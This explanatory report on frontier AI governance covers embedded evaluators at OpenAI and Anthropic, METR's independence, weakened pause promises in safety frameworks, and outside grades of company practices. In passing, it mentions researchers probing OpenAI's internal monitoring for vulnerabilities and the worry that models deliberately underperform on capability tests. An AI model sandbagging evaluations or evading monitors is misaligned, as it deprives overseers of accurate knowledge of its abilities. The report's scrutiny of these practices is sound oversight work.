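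The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of the restrictions. Evaluators wanted access to these companies largely to learn what models do before release, and Transluce will be able to share what it learns about this with the committee but not with the public.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding this work. Accenture is so large that it could probably afford to lose Anthropic as a client, which makes it less vulnerable to financial pressure than a small specialist. But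 it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers believing that AI is safe.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's scheme and praised its choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing the company to admit them, but he argued that the scheme falls well short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI said the scheme fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, which may well be true, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from that pledge, though he hoped the pilot would lead to its fulfilment.

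Transluce, an outside evaluator, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can see a handful of models and a selection of internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether it can see more.

Restrictions on talking to employees may be more damaging than limits on access to files. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wants evaluators to interview staff because staff point out what outsiders have missed.

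These rules most affect employees with bad news to share. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, one of whom said the company's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR. An employee who wants to tell Apollo about a skipped test now has to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which tells readers that there was something to confirm.

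OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving formal statements about things evaluators learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

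Both descriptions can be accurate. Six people with deep access to one training run may learn more about it than most employees know, but they don't have an employee's chance of coming across a problem nobody asked them to look for. Giving them that chance was much of the point of embedding them, so Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Apollo Research itself calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

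### The first findings

METR published the most substantial results so far on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

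They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, so 12 months of work would equal between 13 and 35 months of earlier progress. Including models from other developers gave an estimate of 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the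 change.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same one. METR did what it could by listing which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

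Coverage of the finding left out most of its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and omitted that it applied only to well-specified tasks. NPR reports that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI.

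The assessment was nearly finished when Anthropic announced the agreement on 15 October, so it is not a fair test of that agreement. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models. Later reports should show whether the six embedded staff get more access.

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system before the November agreement. METR reported in October that the two researchers had found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo's four months will run into 2027, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment early that year.

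### Is METR independent enough?

METR has now worked with nearly every company whose safety it assesses, and its critics think it is too close to them. The most detailed criticism is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which was published days after Amodei's essay and answers the question in its title with "No".

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges begins by arguing that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. Curi reports a similar complaint about the Hugging Face investigation. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

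The financial objection is less direct. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, which Gyges points out may be worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, had financed that programme. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

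METR responds that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. According to a summary on its website, its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging what its models can do.

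METR's record also counts in its favour. It told the public that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator that existed to flatter Anthropic would not have done. But METR also admitted that it softened the Frontier Risk Report to preserve working relationships, as Gyges would predict. Friendship may affect which redactions an evaluator fights more than it affects the main conclusion.

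Gyges's point about numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's time. That was enough to answer one question about Anthropic, with wide error bars, but it would not be enough to check whether the company keeps all its safety commitments, as Amodei proposed embedded evaluators should do. Bringing in several organisations helps, and the money that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend might help too, although new evaluators will take time to train.

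Gyges considers METR's lack of authority the least of these objections, but it may be the most serious. A bank can't expel its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the research organisation SaferAI, made a similar point to Curi, saying that the companies' voluntary measures in general rest only on goodwill. A contract with a fixed term and a duty to explain any early termination in public would help in a way that better manners on either side would not, because the company could no longer end the arrangement without consequences.

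METR tentatively planned to repeat its multi-company assessment in late 2026. If METR no longer lets companies withdraw secretly, the public will at least learn which ones start the process and then pull out.

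## How have developers turned the recommendations into their own rules, and why have they rewritten them?

Embedded evaluators can report that a company broke its own rules, but the company writes those rules and can change them. Frontier AI developers put the most important of these rules in their safety frameworks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

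### A rule in five steps

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a typical one, on chemical and biological weapons:

1. Name a dangerous capability. Here it is helping people to make and use such weapons.
2. Set a threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to cause catastrophic damage.
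3. Test for it. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do.
4. Require safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of the users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways round them, and protection of the model's weights against theft.
5. Decide who signs off. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do.

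A release checklist has the same questions for every model, however weak. A framework requires little for a weak model and much more for a dangerous one, so a company can promise expensive safeguards years before it has to put them in place. The drawback is that everything after the third step depends on the tests. If they miss a capability, the company can release the model under the lighter rules without breaking any of them. A checklist item like "Has an outside red team attacked this model?" applies regardless of the test results.

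Tests can underestimate what a model is able to do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A newer worry is that a model may do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

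### From one company's policy to an industry habit

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul a few days later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

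The Seoul commitments spread the if-then format to companies that had no framework, including Meta and xAI. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, so two signatories could both comply while accepting very different levels of danger.

| Company | First framework | Latest text | What triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Capability thresholds in four areas, with plans for the company and separate advice for the industry |
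| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025, with a revision announced in August 2026 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 text, changed in September 2026 | "Critical" capability levels, with "tracked" levels below some of them |
| Meta | February 2025 | A later text, in force by June 2026 | In the 2025 text, how far a model helps someone carry out a catastrophic scenario |
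| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August | August 2025 | Scores on named tests |

xAI's framework is the closest to a checklist. To be released, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous questions it is supposed to refuse, and should lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty called MASK. An auditor could check both numbers in an afternoon, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

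Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that in September Google raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability and introduced tracked levels below its red lines for weapons and misalignment. Tracking these lower levels gives a company time to prepare safeguards before it needs them.

Anthropic's first policy took a similar approach but set specific numbers. The company had to repeat its tests each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to show a warning sign while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger threshold. If a model passed, the next test, after a fourfold increase, would therefore come before the threshold was reached.

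In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold margin because researchers couldn't predict how large the margin should be. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. Both changes are defensible, since a margin nobody can measure gives false comfort and rushed teams test badly. But practical drift also starts this way, when people change a limit to fit what they were already doing.

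### What the frameworks took up

In their frameworks, developers have adopted some of the recommendations of Hendrycks and colleagues more than others. They have mostly adopted practices that concern the model itself, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, red teaming and protection against theft. Staged release has also become more common. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google has kept Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now.

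Developers were less likely to adopt practices that shift power within a company, and three of the five frameworks describe no audits. Anthropic's current policy doesn't reserve a share of staff for safety research and has no rule on reviewing research papers before publication. The experts in GovAI's 2023 survey had similar preferences.

Anthropic has both strengthened and weakened its rules on affirmative evidence of safety. In 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below its thresholds, which put the burden of proof on the company. In 2026 it set a more demanding standard for dangerous models, which requires "a strong argument" that they won't lead to catastrophe. However, this standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

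### The pause promises, before and after

| Company | Earlier promise | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (2023–2025) | Must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all rivals with comparable models have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match (2026) |
| OpenAI | To stop developing a model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards, and to release only models at "medium" or below (2023) | Can release "High" models with sufficient safeguards; halts work on "Critical" ones until it has specified safeguards for them; can relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones (2025) |
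| Google DeepMind | To put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready (2024) | May adopt its measures only if other developers adopt similar ones (2025); releases a model once a "governance function" accepts the remaining risk (2026) |
| Meta | To stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk (2025) | Weaker, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers (2026) |

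xAI is not on the reviewers' list, probably because it had promised so little.

All four companies have at some point made their promises depend on what other developers do. Meta's 2025 text does this through the word "uniquely", since Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable a harm if a rival has already released a model that gives terrorists the same help. OpenAI's condition has more safeguards. To relax a requirement, the company must confirm that the rival has released its model, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

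Anthropic's version replaced the industry's best-known promise to pause. Under the older policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, and that exception has since become the main rule.

Appendix A of the current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models (roughly, those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up). In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close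 to having one, can already make that argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one of the competitors is reckless. Anthropic has no lead, so the first rule doesn't apply. One competitor is unsafe, so the second doesn't either. The policy therefore requires no delay, although this is probably the most dangerous of the three situations. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, and it would have to publish its reasons for continuing. Even so, the burden of proof has changed considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a developer to stop unless it had evidence of safety, whereas Anthropic now has to stop only if it has evidence about its rivals.

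### Why the companies changed them

In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, from February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it had changed its rules. The first reason is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research.

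In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley used rough numbers to show why a company might not stop alone. If the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI first and a 60% chance if a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the rivals don't react. Suppose a public pause has some chance, q, of persuading the others to slow down too, and that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95% (an invented figure). Pausing is then the better choice if

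0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which means that q has to be above about 57%. If the company thinks it is only slightly safer than its rivals, so that the 80% becomes 65%, then q only has to be above 14%. The case against a lone pause therefore rests heavily on how much safer a company believes itself to be, and few companies are good judges of that.

The second reason is that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found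 that uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to define. Version 3.0 described it as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, which are different. In April Anthropic chose the rate of progress. If computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain a year, normal progress is ninefold a year, and doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

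Anthropic revised the definition again in July. A constant overall pace now doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is an acceleration factor of 2, but METR's later estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

Third, some safeguards are beyond any one company. In a study cited by Anthropic, RAND described the level of security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to meet a standard of that kind or stop. It could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent, so it rewrote the policy openly.

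Finally, detailed rules go out of date quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. Now they browse the web, run code and work for long periods without supervision. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a similar problem at OpenAI, whose monitoring rules had not kept up with what its models could do during tests.

### Was the promise ever a safeguard?

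The institute's reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The critics argue that a promise to pause is useful only when it is hard to keep, and that a company that drops the promise as that moment approaches was never restrained by it. The promise may even have left outsiders worse off if they trusted it and pressed less hard for laws.

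Anthropic can reply that it dropped its promise before it came due, since the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. This is true but not very reassuring, because a promise withdrawn when it looks likely to be needed no longer protects anyone, even if it was never broken.

Anthropic's policy achieved something while it lasted. Anthropic says that the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters against biological misuse, and it activated the full set of stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own. We can't know what the companies would have done without the policy, but a deadline that forces teams to finish a filter is useful even if nobody would have obeyed the policy's order to stop.

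But if rivals copied Anthropic's promises because they admired them or feared losing recruits, they can also copy its reasons for abandoning those promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a deeper objection to leading by example. He argues that Anthropic has to be at the front to have the most influence, and that being there encourages others to race towards more dangerous systems as well as better practices. Amodei concedes that this tension is real.

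### Slowing down anyway

In the second half of 2026, two companies slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals. The first was OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while staff tightened security and extended monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

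One reason was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other was that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company suspended internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to stop some work while the test results were still uncertain. OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached the threshold, and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards.

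That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that by 2026 researchers had plenty to study and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei wanted to give safety work time to keep up without halting training.

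In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

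After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

These steps may gain very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

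Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one model of a process nobody has seen, but even the largest is far shorter than Amodei's year or two.

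*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China, but thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the training delay was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have been busy with other stages of training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check more directly by comparing the company's plans from before the decision with how it used its processors in November and December.

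The delay weakens the argument that a company can't slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the delay without any promise from its rivals. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions itself, and its policy would not require it to do the same again.

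## How do companies score when outsiders grade their practices?

Several outside groups read the companies' safety frameworks, compare each revision with the last, and condense what they find into scores for people who don't have time to do this themselves. One is the Future of Life Institute, which publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

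### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies. The institute chose them mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard and whether they were still investing in new ones, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has run on its flagship model, and whether outsiders took part.
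- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): how the company's published rules identify, measure, reduce and govern risk.
- Existential safety (4): its strategy for controlling AI as capable as people or more so, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers.
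- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): what it publishes, which voluntary schemes it has joined (including the G7 questionnaire), and how it lobbies.

Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

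Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they knew well. They graded against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade almost entirely on whistleblowing while another looked mainly at who controls the company.

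The Future of Life Institute converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. The table gives the results, with the change in each overall score since the Winter 2025 edition.

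| Company | Overall | Change | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
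| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | New | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, with six failing grades and none above a D+. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

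The report's text doesn't quite match its table. According to the text, no company exceeds C- for existential safety, which is true but implies that at least one company got a C-, when the best grade in the table is D+. The text also gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, but the table lists a C.

Some of the specific findings are more useful than the letter grades. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, to see how much more harm the first group could do. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

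### How much a grade can move

Readers can't reproduce the published scores from the printed grades. In the order of the table, Anthropic's six letters give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

but its published score is 2.66. The institute averages the domain scores themselves, and the letters are a rougher version of them that it appears to round down. Suppose three reviewers give a company B, B- and C+ for one domain. The mean is 2.67, which falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so the table would show a C+. Anyone who converts that C+ back into a number gets 2.3 and has lost 0.37. If the institute does round down, Anthropic's letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

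The institute does not state its rounding rule, but all nine published scores are higher than the average of the printed letter grades. Rounding to the nearest letter would usually put some scores above the average and some below.

Rounding to the nearest letter would have given Anthropic a B- and kept OpenAI at a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would each have received a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. That would have removed one of the Future of Life Institute's key findings, that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

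OpenAI's overall score has fallen by 0.03 points since Winter 2025, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The institute doesn't disclose how many reviewers graded each domain. If there were four, one reviewer raising one grade by one step would raise OpenAI's overall score by 0.013 to 0.017 points, so two such changes would restore the C+. The scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by 0.01 points, and averaging their published letter grades reverses their order.

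The ranking of the top companies is less sensitive to how the domains are weighted than their grades are. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so existential safety has the same weight as information sharing. If existential safety counted for half, Anthropic's published letter grades would average 2.05 instead of 2.55, OpenAI's would average 1.78, and Google DeepMind's would average 1.57. All three averages would be lower, but the order would stay the same.

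Comparisons between editions need more care because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, in 2026. Participation in the survey also changed. Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that Meta was the only American company that had not answered the previous survey. In 2026, Meta answered and xAI did not. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D.

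Completing the survey is one of the ten indicators in that domain, and the answers supply evidence for several others. The reviewers also based the changes on testing, crediting Meta with doing more and finding "gaping holes" in xAI's. The published grades don't show how much of either change came from safety practices and how much from completing the survey.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's safety framework a C in Summer 2025, a C+ that winter and a B- in Summer 2026, although Anthropic had by then dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers criticised that change but praised the framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews, which may have outweighed the lost promise. A reader who followed only the grades would think that Anthropic's commitments had steadily strengthened.

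### SaferAI's ratings

The research organisation SaferAI examines safety frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

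A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage, and up to 100% for exemplary coverage. A phrase like "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored each criterion, then two others reviewed all the scores, and SaferAI published its reasons for each of the 780 results.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored close to zero for looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

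Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best existing provision for every criterion. It was 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. This is a good answer to companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because a competitor has already made each one. But the score measures written provisions, so it doesn't show that one company could carry them all out together.

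As the paper discloses, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, which still contained the old pause promise. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are best read as a record of that year.

These scores can't be compared with SaferAI's first ratings either, which Chow (2024) covered for Time in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. Those ratings used all of a company's public documents. SaferAI later rated only the frameworks, partly because larger companies publish more and could score better for that reason alone.

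### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Other studies look for evidence that a company kept a particular promise.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models with red teams, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

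*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

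A single indicator separates each of the top four companies from the next. Two researchers scored every company independently and at first agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company before the whole team discussed the differences, so the order of the top four means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

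Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. The paper gives this figure in its abstract but 22.9% in its results, and its other figures show that 17% is correct. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest scores, with two points each, so Amazon and Google must have earned one each. The total is therefore 8 out of 48, or 17%.

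Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%, but this is partly because half of the 16 made no models that produce images or audio, and most or all of those got full marks for having nothing to mark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Wang and colleagues say they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory, because the promise was so vague.

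The study doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. All the companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023 or would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months.

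Newer evidence on the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to interpret, because checking whether a company has published one takes little judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had kept the promise and six had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The count doesn't show whether the 12 follow their frameworks.

### Where the rankings agree

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
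|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 18% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Not a signatory |

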